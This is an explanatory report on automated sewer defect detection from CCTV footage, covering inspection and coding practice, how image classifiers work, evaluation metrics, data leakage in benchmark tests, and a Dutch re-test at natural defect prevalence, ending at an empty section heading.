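# Automated Sewer Defect Detection: Benchmark Scores and Performance in the Field

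## How sewers are inspected and how a detector is scored

Automated sewer defect detection uses computer vision (software that extracts information from images) to find cracks, roots, displaced joints and other faults in footage from inside sewer pipes. Most sewers are too narrow or dangerous for a person to enter, so utilities send in a camera on a remotely driven vehicle, a method called closed-circuit television (CCTV) inspection. A trained inspector watches the video and logs each defect by hand, which is slow work on a long network. The United States alone has more than 1.28 million kilometres of public sewer, according to *A Deep Dive into Computer Vision Aided Sewer Inspections* (Haurum, 2022), a doctoral thesis from Aalborg University.

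Researchers have tried to automate part of this work since the early 1990s. Their results depend a good deal on how they test the software. Developers train and judge nearly every detector against inspectors' records, so it helps to know first how inspectors make those records.

### From the manhole to the repair decision

Crews normally clean the pipe before filming, and the International Society for Trenchless Technology (ISTT) advises cleaning it as far as is practicable. Cleaning improves the view but also removes evidence. Haurum notes that crews commonly cut roots during high-pressure flushing, so footage from a freshly flushed pipe is a poor guide to whether roots are a problem there.

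The crew then lowers the vehicle down a manhole. It is a small tractor with lights and a camera that swivels through a hemisphere. A cable connects it to a van at street level, where the inspector steers and watches a monitor. The length of cable let out gives the position of whatever is on screen. ISTT sets zero where the picture shows the edge between manhole and pipe, while in SAWPA's *CCTV Manual* (2023), from a Californian water agency, the operator typically sets the counter about 8 feet inside the pipe and estimates the position of anything before that. An offset of this size matters little to a repair crew, but because of it, someone who later turns old inspections into training data can attach a code to the wrong frame.

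The inspector drives the camera toward the next manhole, stopping to turn it on anything suspicious. Mist and glare can spoil the view, and an obstacle can end the run, though the crew may try again from another manhole. The University of British Columbia's specification for contractors, *CCTV Pipeline Inspection* (2025), limits payment for a blocked survey to the length covered before the crew gave up, and it uses a special code to mark stretches where the camera was under water. A completed inspection can therefore cover only part of the pipe identified in its file name.

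The inspector records defects using standard codes, which let an engineer understand a pipe from the report without watching the video. North and South America use PACP, the Pipeline Assessment Certification Program, which grew out of a British manual. Europe has the standard EN 13508-2. BSI's *Investigation and assessment of drain and sewer systems outside buildings* explains that EN 13508-2 covers how to describe what is in the pipe and generally does not specify how to carry out the inspection. *Asset Management* (Stanić, 2013) gave students at Delft a list in which codes beginning with BA concern the pipe itself (BAB is a fissure, BAJ a displaced joint) and codes beginning with BB concern things inside it (BBA is roots, BBC settled deposits).

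Denmark's national version has 18 categories, most with four levels of severity. Besides the label, the inspector records the distance along the pipe and a clock position on the wall, with 12 at the top. Haurum describes two Danish rules that matter for anyone training software. If the same kind of defect occurs several times within a metre, the inspector needs to log only the worst one. The meaning of a severity level can also depend on the pipe's material, so the picture alone doesn't determine the code. For example, the highest level of "cracks, breaks, and collapses" can be a total collapse in a rigid concrete pipe, while a single crack is enough in a flexible plastic pipe.

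Inspectors' codes are used to calculate a condition grade, a score for the whole pipe. Denmark's runs from 0 (perfect) to 10 (critical) and is based on the type, severity and frequency of the defects. PACP grades each defect from 1 to 5 and offers several ways to combine the grades. DC Water's *Potomac Interceptor Inspection Reports* (2026) give PACP scores for an 1,800-foot length of a large sewer near Washington. Its "quick score" in October 2024 was 544Z, which means four structural defects of grade 5 and more than ten of grade 4. Its structural index, in effect the average grade of the recorded structural defects, was 3.01. This average can fall when an inspector records more minor defects. The index had been 3.69 in 2017 and 2.60 in June 2024, although DC Water's engineers saw much the same wear in the stretch they checked on the later videos.

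The grade then informs spending decisions. In The Hague, according to Stanić, a class 3 crack led to no action, while a class 4 crack led to replacement of the pipe. For surface damage, class 4 meant testing a core drilled from the wall, and only class 5 meant replacement. An error of one class, by a person or a program, can therefore change the decision from no action to replacement, or the reverse. Japan sets deadlines for the work. Kitakyushu City's *下水道管路の全国特別重点調査にかかる調査結果について（報告）* (2026) sorted 49.1 km of large, old sewers into 41.3 km with no abnormality, 5.0 km that need work within about a year and 2.8 km that need it within five years.

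### What a missed defect can lead to

The worst outcome is a collapse. On 28 January 2025, a road junction in Yashio, north of Tokyo, caved in above a corroded sewer, and a truck fell into the hole. The driver died, and officials asked about 1.2 million people to limit their sewer use for about two weeks, according to the investigating committee's full report (Saitama Prefecture, *八潮市で発生した道路陥没事故に関する原因究明委員会報告書*, 2026).

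A camera went through that sewer in fiscal 2021, but spray and current kept it from recording the stretch that later failed, according to Saitama Prefecture's *八潮市で発生した道路陥没事故に関する原因究明委員会 報告書 概要版* (2026). The whole length between the two manholes, including the unseen part, was still ranked B for corrosion. Rank B means exposed aggregate (the stones in the concrete) and rank A means exposed steel reinforcement, according to the minutes in Saitama Prefecture's *第2回 八潮市で発生した道路陥没事故に関する原因究明委員会 議事要旨* (2025). An industry association told the committee that B was a reasonable reading, but the committee later concluded that even the existing footage could have supported an A. The committee found that closer attention could have revealed the growing risk but would not necessarily have made the sinkhole foreseeable, according to Jiji Press' *Pipe Corrosion Confirmed as Cause of 2025 Saitama Sinkhole*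 (2026). Intensive inspections across Japan afterwards found that 748 of 4,692 kilometres needed action, according to Jiji Press' *748 km of Japan's Sewers Classified as Requiring Action* (2026).

The other major harm is pollution. The Potomac Interceptor, the sewer near Washington, broke on 19 January 2026 and released more than 200 million gallons of raw sewage into the Potomac River, according to the US Justice Department. The river took nearly nine months to return to normal, according to a utility announcement reported in *Potomac River returns to normal 9 months after sewer line collapse* (Rosenthal, 2026). Investigators had not determined the cause when the trade magazine ENR covered the case, though the utility suspected boulders that the original builders may have used as fill. The four earlier inspections had recorded wear, so the break was not simply a missed defect. The utility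 did not take the wear as a sign of near-term failure, and it had planned to start rehabilitation that summer (DC Water, 2026). The last inspection also recorded two grade 5 "holes" just upstream of the break, but engineers reviewed them and decided that both were dark patches of concrete.

Less dramatic failures are far more common, such as roots and deposits narrowing a pipe until it backs up and floods. If an inspection misses a deposit, the utility's flood model also leaves it out. In the model Stanić presents, class 4 deposits on the pipe wall reduce the pipe's diameter by 35 or 45 percent. False alarms cost money too, since a utility may dig up a sound pipe. Haurum reports that because utilities cannot inspect everything regularly, they already replace pipes 15 to 25 years earlier than they first projected.

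### What the software does with an image

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A convolutional network, for years the standard tool in this field, slides small filters over the grid, each a square of weights, such as three by three. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. Each filter's sums form a new grid, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a thin dark line. The next layer applies filters to these new grids. Because the network also shrinks the grids, each value in a late layer depends on a large part of the image. A final layer turns those values into one score per defect class.

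The software learns its filters during training rather than using ones designed by hand. Over many thousands of images, it compares its scores with the inspector's labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The weights can come to reflect anything that regularly accompanies a label, including the defect but possibly also signs that the inspector had stopped and turned the camera toward the wall.

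A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers that also encodes its position. In its central operation, called attention, the network calculates a weight between each patch and every patch in the image, based on how well their lists match after a transformation learned in training. It then replaces each patch's list with a weighted mixture of all the patches' lists. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches, so one round of attention covers 38,416 pairings. This suits some sewer defects, such as a displaced joint, which appears as a ring around the whole pipe. Attention can relate the ring's left and right edges in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs several layers to bring them together. But a transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about images and usually needs more training data. Some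 designs, including one of Haurum's, feed the output of convolutional layers into a transformer.

Either type of network can perform different tasks. *Sewer pipeline condition assessment and defect detection using computer vision* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues) distinguishes three: classification assigns labels to a whole image, object detection draws a box around each defect, and segmentation marks the defect's pixels. Classification can be a choice between "defect" and "no defect", or it can allow several labels per image, since roots, for example, often grow through a displaced joint.

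Coding a whole pipe is harder than any of these tasks. If a root stays in view for eight seconds at 25 frames a second, a classifier labels it 200 times, but the inspection report needs one entry with the right code, severity, distance and clock position. The software has to merge those 200 labels without also merging in a second root half a metre further on. The tester has to decide whether a detection at 31.2 metres matches a defect that the inspector logged at 31.9. So a good score on single images doesn't show that a program can produce an inspection report.

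### Recall, precision and the effect of rare defects

Most scores are calculated from four counts. The table below illustrates them with invented numbers for a detector that examined 10,000 images, 500 of which show a defect.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect present | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| No defect | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of images that contain a defect, here 500 of 10,000, or 5 percent. Recall is the share of real defects that the detector finds, here 450 of 500, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of defect-free images that it correctly passes, here 8,550 of 9,500, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are real defects, here only 450 of 1,400, or 32 percent.

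This detector's accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right, is 90 percent. A program that never reported a defect would score 95 percent on the same images.

The low precision follows from prevalence. Write r for recall, s for specificity and p for prevalence. Real defects make up a share p of the images, and the detector finds r of them, so correct alarms are r·p of all images. Clean images make up 1 − p, and the detector wrongly flags 1 − s of those. Dividing correct alarms by all alarms gives

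precision = r·p / (r·p + (1−s)(1−p))

A detector with 90 percent recall and 90 percent specificity has a precision of 90 percent if half the test images show a defect, 32 percent at a prevalence of 5 percent, and about 8 percent at a prevalence of 1 percent. For half its alarms to be correct at 1 percent prevalence, with the same recall, it would need a specificity of about 99.1 percent. The formula holds recall and specificity fixed, but in practice they change too, because the defects people pick for a test set tend to be the clear ones.

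The false alarm rate also depends on whether one counts images or pipes. If errors were independent, a detector with 99 percent specificity per image would raise at least one false alarm in about 99 of every 100 sound pipes, given 500 clean images of each. Errors on neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the true figure is lower, but still high enough to be a concern.

All of these counts assume a correct answer for each image. In practice, that answer is the code an inspector assigned, and inspectors miss defects too. In the examination results that Stanić showed, they missed about a quarter of them.

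### Scores that combine several numbers

A detector gives each image a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold raises recall and adds false alarms. Some measures summarise performance across all thresholds, while others describe it at just one.

- AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random defective image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing, and prevalence does not affect it.
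- AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Guessing earns a value equal to the prevalence, which makes AUPR much harder to push up when defects are rare.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, 2PR / (P + R), and it is 0.47 for the detector in the table.
- F2, or 5PR / (4P + R), gives recall more weight, on the view that a missed defect costs more than a false alarm. The same detector gets 0.66, and the public Danish dataset Sewer-ML uses a variant, F2-CIW, that also weights each class by its importance.
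- Mean average precision is the usual score for boxes: the area under the precision–recall curve for each defect class, averaged over the classes. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the labelled box enough, often by half of the area that the two cover together.

For a utility, the most useful figure is often precision at a fixed recall. The utility decides what share of defects the detector must find, say 90 percent, sets the threshold to reach it, and then checks what share of the alarms are real. With several defect classes, the score also depends on how it is averaged. Nguyen and colleagues point out that pooling all the counts favours the common classes, while averaging class by class gives rare collapses the same weight as everyday deposits.

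### Five kinds of test

The same score can mean very different things depending on the test footage. Most tests that researchers and utilities run fall into five kinds, which can be ordered from least to most realistic.

1. A random split of selected images. Researchers gather pictures that people have picked, usually because the defect is clear, centred or common, then shuffle them and set some aside for testing. Two frames of the same crack, a fraction of a second apart, can land on opposite sides of the split. This is data leakage, and it rewards a network for memorising that crack.

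2. Held-out inspections. Here the split runs between whole inspections, so no pipe contributes to both training and testing. That removes most near-copies. The images may still be a selection, for example only the frames where an inspector stopped to log something.

3. Unselected footage at natural prevalence. The test takes the video as the camera recorded it, with its long runs of clean wall, its blur and its dirty water, from pipes that played no part in training. False alarms now appear at their real rate.

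4. A new city or camera. The footage comes from a network with other materials, building habits, equipment or coding customs, a difference that researchers call distribution shift. Haurum warns that a solution for one utility, or for one small part of a city, may not carry over to another.

5. Live use by a utility. The detector runs in ordinary work, and people act on its output. One can then measure hours saved and repair decisions changed, but recall becomes harder to establish, because someone has to go back and check a sample of the pipes that the detector passed.

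Some studies do not fit neatly into one of these. For example, a team may test its detector in a new city, but only on clear pictures that an inspector chose. The pipes are new to the detector, but the images are as easy as those in a random split, and a utility should take this into account when reading the score.

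## High published scores on selected images

Many of the best-known scores for sewer defect detectors come from selected image sets. One example is the scores in *Automated defect classification in sewer closed circuit television inspections using deep convolutional neural networks* (Kumar, Abraham and colleagues, 2018). The group, from Purdue University, was among the first to train convolutional networks on sewer images.

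### One network for each defect

Kumar's team collected 12,000 images of round concrete, iron and clay pipes, 203 or 254 mm across, from American inspections coded under PACP. According to Haurum, the team used 7,500 images for training, 2,500 for tuning and 2,000 for testing, and repeated the process five times, dividing the images differently each time. The team also used data augmentation, adding altered copies to increase the number of images up to a thousandfold.

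The team trained three separate networks, for roots, deposits and cracks. Each network classifies an image as containing its own defect or not. Every image goes through all three, so it can receive several labels or none. This breaks a hard problem into smaller ones that need less data. But the computer has to run three networks on every frame, and no network can use the fact that certain defects tend to occur together.

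On average, the three networks reached 86.2% accuracy, 87.7% precision and 90.6% recall. But Meijer (2023) points out in *Machine learning and computer vision for urban drainage inspections*, a doctoral thesis from Leiden, that half the images in each test set showed the defect being tested for. In ordinary footage the share is closer to one in a hundred, so the precision figure does not apply there.

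By Haurum's count, only about 1,000 of the 12,000 images showed no defect, so many of the "no root" pictures that made up the other half of the test images probably showed a crack or a deposit. Telling a root from a crack is a different task from telling a root from a wet joint, a patch of glare or plain wall, and plain wall is most of what a sewer camera films.

### Other studies of the same kind

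Earlier studies used far fewer images. Chae and Abraham (2001) trained a small neural network on 20 images to judge whether a pipe wall was cracked and how badly. Meijer counts 13 test images, while Haurum's figures imply 172. Guo and colleagues (2009) aligned pairs of images and subtracted one from the other so that anything unusual stood out. Halfawy and Hengmeechai (2014) counted the directions of the edges in each part of an image and trained a classifier to recognize which counts indicated roots. Myrans and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on a short numerical summary of each image's overall appearance. They tested in 25 rounds, holding back a different twenty-fifth of the images each time.

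Later teams used detectors that draw boxes around defects. In *A deep learning-based framework for an automated defect detection system for sewer pipes*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained YOLOv3, a fast general-purpose detector, on footage from Edmonton, Canada. They trained it to detect six types of defect and one normal feature, the tap, where a side pipe joins the sewer. A program found when an inspector had logged a defect and extracted a run of frames from just before and after that moment. The team then shuffled the frames into training and test sets, so near-copies could end up in both.

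Chen, Sharifuzzaman and colleagues (2023) reported the highest score in this section, 99.5% accuracy, for their RegNet+ network in *Deep Learning Based Underground Sewer Defect Classification Using a Modified RegNet*. In the most recent paper, *Deep Learning for Automated Sewer Defect Detection* (2025), researchers at Istanbul's water utility and Yildiz Technical University compared detectors.

Haurum lists the measures that the older studies used but leaves out the scores, because the studies' tasks, measures and images differ too much for a fair comparison. Some rows of the table therefore have only the name of the measure, and the last column is not a ranking.

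| Study | Images | Share with a defect | How the test images were set apart | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and Abraham (2001) | 192 | not stated | 20 for training, the rest for testing | accuracy |
| Guo and colleagues (2009) | 103 | 49.5% | all used for testing | accuracy, false alarm rate |
| Halfawy and Hengmeechai (2014) | 1,100 | 50% | 1,000 for training, 100 for testing | accuracy, precision, AUROC |
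| Myrans and colleagues (2018), defect or not | 1,000 | 37.7% | 25 rounds | over 80% accuracy |
| Myrans and colleagues (2018), type of defect | 2,260 | 100% | 25 rounds | accuracy |
| Kumar and colleagues (2018) | 12,000 | 91.7% overall, 50% in each test set | 2,000 for testing, five rounds | 86.2% accuracy, 87.7% precision |
| Yin and colleagues (2020) | 3,664 | frames chosen around logged defects and taps | random, 15% for testing | mean average precision 85.37% |
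| Chen and colleagues (2023) | about 5,700 before augmentation | 100% | random, 15% for testing, after augmentation | 99.5% accuracy |
| *Deep Learning for Automated Sewer Defect Detection* (2025) | 13,491 | 100% | by video, 10% for testing | F1 79.03%, recall 81.10% |

The 99.5% score is less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues took their pictures from 7,733 inspection videos and sorted them into 20 classes of defect, with no class for sound pipe. Some classes were small, with only 75 pictures of temporary obstructions, so they added cropped, mirrored and tilted copies until every class had 600 images. They set aside 15% of the images for testing only after adding the copies, so a test picture of an obstruction almost certainly had another version of the same picture in the training set.

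They then tried six combinations of training settings, scored each on the test images and reported the best. The improvement over the earlier score of 98.79% amounts to about 13 of the 1,800 test images. The paper also gives inconsistent results for the networks used for comparison. For GoogLeNet, for example, it gives a test accuracy of 82.5% in one place and 57.4% in another.

### How selection makes the task easier

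An inspector who stops at a defect often zooms in, so a frame from that moment shows the defect large, central and sharp. Meijer objects that classifying such images automates little of the inspection, because a person has already found the defect and the software only has to name it.

It is hard to tell how many studies this affects. Meijer writes only that it is "apparently" the case in some of them, and Haurum found that papers often leave out where the footage came from or how people labelled it. The effect also depends on local practice. In Edmonton, operators usually stop at taps and at severe defects such as holes, but not at cracks. Framing would therefore have helped a detector trained there more with holes than with cracks.

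Zooming in can help by making a crack cover more pixels. RegNet+ takes images 224 pixels wide. If an image covers 250 mm of pipe wall, a crack 1 mm wide is less than one pixel wide. If the operator zooms in until the image covers 50 mm, the same crack is more than four pixels wide.

A network can also learn to distinguish close-ups of the wall from views straight down the pipe instead of recognizing defects. Testers can guard against this by including close-ups of undamaged wall. Another check is class activation mapping, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. Kumar used it for diagnosis in a later doctoral thesis, *Leveraging Big Data and Deep Learning for Economical Condition Assessment of Wastewater Pipelines*.

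People who build image sets also tend to remove poor images. In Istanbul, crews often drive the camera at 0.35 to 0.50 metres per second, above the recommended maximum of 0.25, which blurs the images. Two annotators removed the frames with too much blur. This helps keep the labels clean, but the blur comes from how crews normally work, so a detector in daily use would have to handle it.

The same team limited the test to eight defect classes, which cover about 90% of the defects reported in the city. It also labelled only the main defect in each picture. This may have lowered the scores a little, since a correct box around a second defect would count as a false alarm.

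Some tests contain no defect-free images. Haurum's tables include seven such image sets, among them the 2,260 pictures that Myrans and colleagues sorted into 13 types of defect. These tests measure how well a program distinguishes one type of defect from another, but not how often it reports a defect in a sound pipe.

Researchers disagree about whether images without defects belong in a test. Chen and colleagues criticise the other Myrans study because more than half of its 1,000 images showed no defect, while Meijer criticises it for having too few such images. Meijer's view is more useful to a utility that wants to know how a detector will perform in its own pipes, because most of the utility's footage will show no defects.

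A later test by the Purdue group gives some idea of the effect of selecting images. *Leveraging Big Data and Deep Learning for the Condition Assessment of Wastewater Pipelines* (2020), a Water Research Foundation webcast about the group's project, reports 90% recall and 50% precision on ten CCTV videos of clay pipe from Alabama and Ohio. The 2018 networks had almost the same recall but 87.7% precision. The results are only loosely comparable, since the later system was a different detector and looked for fissures, roots and side connections, and ten videos is a small sample. Still, one would expect similar recall and much lower precision when a test moves from selected images to video with long stretches of clean wall.

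### Three obstacles to comparing results

The published scores do not show whether RegNet+ is better than Kumar's three networks. Haurum and his supervisor, Thomas Moeslund, described this problem in a 2020 survey of 113 papers published since 1994. They concluded that sewer research lagged several years behind the rest of computer vision and blamed the lack of public data, open code and a common test.

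Nearly every group worked on its own images, which it often could not share because a utility or an industrial partner owned the footage. In their survey, Haurum and Moeslund found only two groups that offered their data on request, Myrans and colleagues and Xie and colleagues. Xie's group was also the only one to put its code in a public repository, though a few others printed scripts in a paper or thesis. Researchers therefore rarely ran an older method on their own images to see whether the new one was better.

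Testing methods varied just as much. Accuracy was the most common measure for classifiers, even on image sets where one class far outnumbered the others and accuracy means little. Several detection papers reported no numerical results. The pipes were mostly round and made of rigid materials such as concrete or clay. Plastic pipes did not appear in the literature until 2012, and few studies had covered relined pipes.

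Haurum and Moeslund compared this with ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs on which computer vision groups tested their methods. They credited such shared tests with much of the progress in computer vision, and recommended free benchmark data, standard measures and open code for sewer inspection too. In 2021 they released a public image set, Sewer-ML.

The three obstacles are probably also part of why groups kept using selected image sets. A group that has to find and label its own pictures has good reason to choose a few clear ones. When no two groups used the same images, it was hard to show that a particular score was too high.

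### What these tests are good for

Early research needs quick tests, and selected images take less work to prepare than unselected footage. In Istanbul, two experts spent about four months drawing boxes on 13,491 images. If one frame in a hundred shows a defect, a team must check about 100,000 frames of unselected footage to find 1,000 defects. With a small selected set, it can compare several designs in far less time. For example, Kumar, Jahanshahi and others used 3,800 annotated images to compare the speed and precision of three ready-made detectors in *Deep learning-based automated detection of sewer defects in CCTV videos* (2020).

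Haurum and Moeslund argue for image sets with equal numbers of normal and defective pictures, because a network trained mostly on clean pipe may simply learn to label every image clean. They would also leave the rarest defects out of the general task and develop special methods for them, though they acknowledge that these defects are arguably the most important. The argument for balance is a good one for training but weaker for testing, since a team can train on a balanced set and still test on ordinary footage.

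A selected set of images is also a poor way to choose between designs once all of them score close to 100%. Chen and colleagues' RegNet+ scored 98.79% and the original RegNet 98.68%, a difference of about two pictures in 1,800. When they trained both networks with Adam, another common method, the ranking reversed, with the original scoring 96.6% to 98.5% and RegNet+ 80.2% to 85.1%.

Researchers did not always present their scores as a forecast of field performance. In his thesis, Kumar describes the work as an iterative process that began with a five-layer network and ended with a larger two-step system. Water Research Foundation's *Leveraging Big-Data and Deep Learning for Economical Condition Assessment of Wastewater Pipelines*, a summary of the same Purdue project, calls the system a proof of concept. The group also planned for a person to confirm or reject each detection, an arrangement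 that could save time even at 50% precision. Chen and colleagues, however, wrote that their model could be used in real-world monitoring, although they had not tested it on any pictures of sound pipes.

### Whether recent papers still test this way

Nearly all the scores in the table are from before 2025, and both the scores and the networks that produced them are now dated. Test methods have changed more slowly than the networks. The 2025 Istanbul comparison still uses hand-picked frames that all show a defect, and the utility does not release the images.

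It does make an important improvement on the earlier studies by dividing the data by video, so no recording was used for both training and testing. The researchers also usually took only one frame per video for each type of defect. They published their trained models, so other utilities can try them on their own footage.

The best detector in the comparison, a transformer called RT-DETR v2, reached an average F1 of 79.03% across the classes. The stricter split may be one reason this is so far below the 99.5% for RegNet+, but drawing a box around a defect is also harder than naming it. F1 was above 90% for roots and displaced joints, but only 63.17% for the class that combines cracks, breaks and collapses, even though people had already removed the blurred frames.

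## A re-test on 2.2 million unselected Dutch images

Meijer's criticism of selected image sets comes from a study in which he and three colleagues tried to avoid them. *A Defect Classification Methodology for Sewer Image Sets with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Meijer, Scholten and colleagues, 2019) used every forward-facing image from 30 ordinary Dutch inspections, and more than 99% of the images show no defect. The researchers considered their testing method a more important contribution than their network. The network is small by today's standards, and a newer design would probably score higher, but the effect of rare defects on precision is arithmetic and applies to newer networks too.

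### Images taken without an inspector's framing

The Dutch inspection company vandervalk+degroot supplied the images. Its camera system, Panoramo, takes a still picture with a strobe light every 5 cm, so the vehicle does not have to stop to get sharp pictures. The operator centres the camera in the pipe, starts the recording and does not turn or zoom the camera after that. An inspector later looks for defects in a virtual model that software builds from the pictures.

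A network therefore cannot use an inspector's zooming and turning as a cue. But the images are easier than ordinary footage in one respect, because the strobe prevents much of the blur that a moving video camera produces.

The set has 2,202,582 images from 3,350 concrete pipes in 11 municipalities. The pipes are 300 to 1,000 mm in diameter and average about 660 images, or 33 metres, each. The researchers took their labels from the inspectors' reports, which use EN 13508-2 codes. For example, the entry BBAC2 at 38.40 metres means a complex mass of roots that narrows the pipe by up to 10%. Because the images are exactly 5 cm apart, the researchers could work out which ones should show those roots.

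The re-test covers only the twelve most common types of defect. These appear in just 17,663 images (0.8%), but 2,512 of the pipes (75%) have at least one.

### Why a random split leaks

If a team shuffled these images and set aside a fifth for testing, nearly every test image would have neighbours 5 cm before and after it, with a 96% chance that at least one of them was in the training set. A network could then do well by matching each test image to its near-copy and repeating the label.

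Removing near-copies would not be enough, because an inspection usually covers one neighbourhood, where the pipes tend to be of similar age and material. If the old pipes in one street let in groundwater along much of their length, a network can learn to associate the look of that street's concrete with infiltration. It will then score well on other images from the same street, even if it cannot recognise infiltration elsewhere. Meijer writes that many earlier studies ran this risk by randomly splitting images of the same pipe between training and test sets.

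Meijer and colleagues did not run a random split for comparison, so nobody knows how much it would have raised their scores. Results from other fields vary. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of test images for sorting data-centre hardware, a random split would leave 75% of the images with a near-copy in training. But near-copies do not always raise the score much. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.916 with a random split and 0.899 when all patches of a scene stayed together. Over a longer series, the random split scored higher in only 20 of 30 runs.

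Sewer image sets are especially prone to near-copies because the camera vehicle often stands still. *AI-Based Culvert-Sewer Inspection* (2026) describes 12,230 frames taken every four to ten seconds from 580 videos. After dividing the frames into training and test sets, the researchers gave each image a short code, designed to be similar for similar images. They then dropped every training image whose code was close to that of a test image, which cut the training set from 8,561 images to 2,922. Some of the dropped images may have shown different pipes that looked similar. Different-looking views of the same pipe could also remain in both sets.

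The same mistake occurs in safety-relevant work elsewhere. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an automotive vision engineer describes pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. They examined civil war prediction more closely and found that, after they corrected for leakage, complex models did not perform substantively better than decades-old statistical methods.

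### Leave-two-inspections-out validation

To prevent leakage, Meijer and colleagues kept whole inspections together. They adapted the method from medical studies that hold back all the data from one patient at a time. It works as follows:

1. Group the images by inspection, which gives 30 groups.
2. Set aside one inspection for testing and another for validation, which here means deciding when to stop training.
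3. Train a network on the other 28 inspections. Check its AUROC on the validation inspection after every 500 batches of 50 images, and stop once 25 checks in a row bring no improvement or the AUROC drops by more than 1%.
4. Run the network on the test inspection, with its natural mix of clean and defective images.
5. Start again with a new network and a different test inspection, until each of the 30 has been the test once.

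Every image then has a score from a network that did not train on any picture from the same inspection. The validation inspection has to be separate from the test inspection because otherwise the researchers would stop training at the point that happened to suit the test images. The method takes a lot of computing time, since it requires 30 networks, each of which took about five hours to train.

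The researchers did rebalance the training images. At 0.8% prevalence, about two in three batches of 50 would contain no defect at all, so they entered each defective image five times. They also made missed defects count for more in training. For each image, the network's error is

error = −Σ [W·y·log ŷ + (1 − y)·log(1 − ŷ)]

summed over the twelve types of defect. Here y is 1 if the inspector's report puts that defect in the image and 0 if it does not, and ŷ is the network's score, between 0 and 1. W sets how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A team that considers a miss 100 times as costly would set W to 100.

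A score of 0.6 from one network may correspond to 0.4 from another. To combine the results, the researchers therefore chose a required recall of 90%, 95% or 99% and found the threshold that reached it in each round. They then took weighted averages of the specificity and precision at those thresholds over the rounds.

The test is a little easier than real use because finding the threshold that gives 90% recall requires the correct answers for the test inspection. A utility has to set its threshold beforehand, and in a new neighbourhood the recall may be 80% or 95%. The researchers also chose their network's layout by experimenting on part of the same data, which may have slightly improved its results.

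The method separates training and test images by inspection, not by municipality. The 30 inspections came from 11 municipalities, so some test pipes must have come from a municipality that also supplied training images. Every pipe was concrete and was filmed with the same type of camera. The results therefore apply to new pipes similar to those used in training, and performance could be lower with a different camera or pipe material.

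### Finding any defect at natural prevalence

The simplest task was to decide whether an image showed any of the twelve defects. For this, the researchers averaged the network's twelve scores. The AUROC was 0.871, but the AUPR was very low at 0.068, though still more than eight times the 0.008 expected from guessing.

At 90% recall, the specificity was 0.649 and the precision 0.021, so about 98 of every 100 alarms were false. At 99% recall, the precision was 0.009, hardly better than flagging every image.

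The precision formula shows how much of this comes from prevalence. The table below applies the same 90% recall and 64.9% specificity to two sets of 10,000 images.

| | Half show a defect | 0.8% show a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a defect | 5,000 | 80 |
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 72 |
| Clean images | 5,000 | 9,920 |
| False alarms | 1,755 | 3,482 |
| Precision | 72% | 2% |

This detector would look fairly good in a balanced test, where nearly three in four of its alarms would be correct. In ordinary footage, it would raise 48 false alarms for every correct one. To get half its alarms right there, it would have to cut its false alarms by about 98% without missing any more defects.

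The same calculation works for the Purdue networks of Kumar and colleagues, which averaged 87.7% precision and 90.6% recall on balanced test images. Those figures imply a specificity of about 87%. If recall and specificity stayed the same at 0.8% prevalence, precision would be about 5%. The rarity of defects would therefore be enough to explain most of the gap between 87.7% and 2% precision, even if the Dutch images were no harder.

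### Differences between defects

The network did much better on some defects than on others. The table gives its results on single images for nine of the twelve types.

| Defect | Images showing it | AUROC | AUPR | Specificity at 90% recall | Specificity at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruding connection | 1,004 | 0.958 | 0.134 | 0.916 | 0.741 |
| Defective connection | 838 | 0.961 | 0.064 | 0.901 | 0.703 |
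| Fissure | 1,442 | 0.892 | 0.138 | 0.754 | 0.550 |
| Roots | 629 | 0.909 | 0.049 | 0.728 | 0.561 |
| Displaced joint | 4,988 | 0.900 | 0.072 | 0.691 | 0.262 |
| Infiltration | 7,565 | 0.869 | 0.090 | 0.622 | 0.253 |
| Settled deposits | 219 | 0.772 | 0.002 | 0.510 | 0.442 |
| Attached deposits | 338 | 0.726 | 0.003 | 0.388 | 0.281 |
| Porous pipe | 187 | 0.599 | 0.001 | 0.349 | 0.307 |

An intruding connection is a side pipe that sticks out into the sewer. Its distinct shape probably makes it easier to recognise than a porous wall, where only the texture of the concrete differs. The network did little better on porous pipes than random guessing, which would give an AUROC of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.10 at 90% recall.

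The three defect types with the worst scores are all rare, but a lack of training images cannot be the only reason. Intruding sealing material appeared in even fewer images (173), but its specificity at 90% recall was 0.780. Infiltration had the most images of any type and scored below average.

For the rare defects, 90% and 99% recall can amount to the same requirement. If a test inspection has only five images of porous pipe, a detector must find all five to reach either level. This probably helps explain why specificity for porous pipe falls only from 0.349 to 0.307 when the recall requirement rises from 90% to 99%, while for displaced joints it falls from 0.691 to 0.262.

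The paper's precision figures for individual defects are harder to use because they don't agree with its specificity figures. For fissures at 90% recall, it gives a specificity of 75.4% and a precision of 3.6%. Applied to all 2.2 million images, that specificity means about 541,000 false alarms and 1,298 correct ones, a precision of 0.24%. Meijer notes in the thesis that the numbers do not add up perfectly because each is an average over 30 rounds, but a fifteenfold difference is too large to be a rounding error. The figures for finding any defect do agree with each other, and the workload estimates below use specificity rather than precision.

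### A copy of the Purdue network

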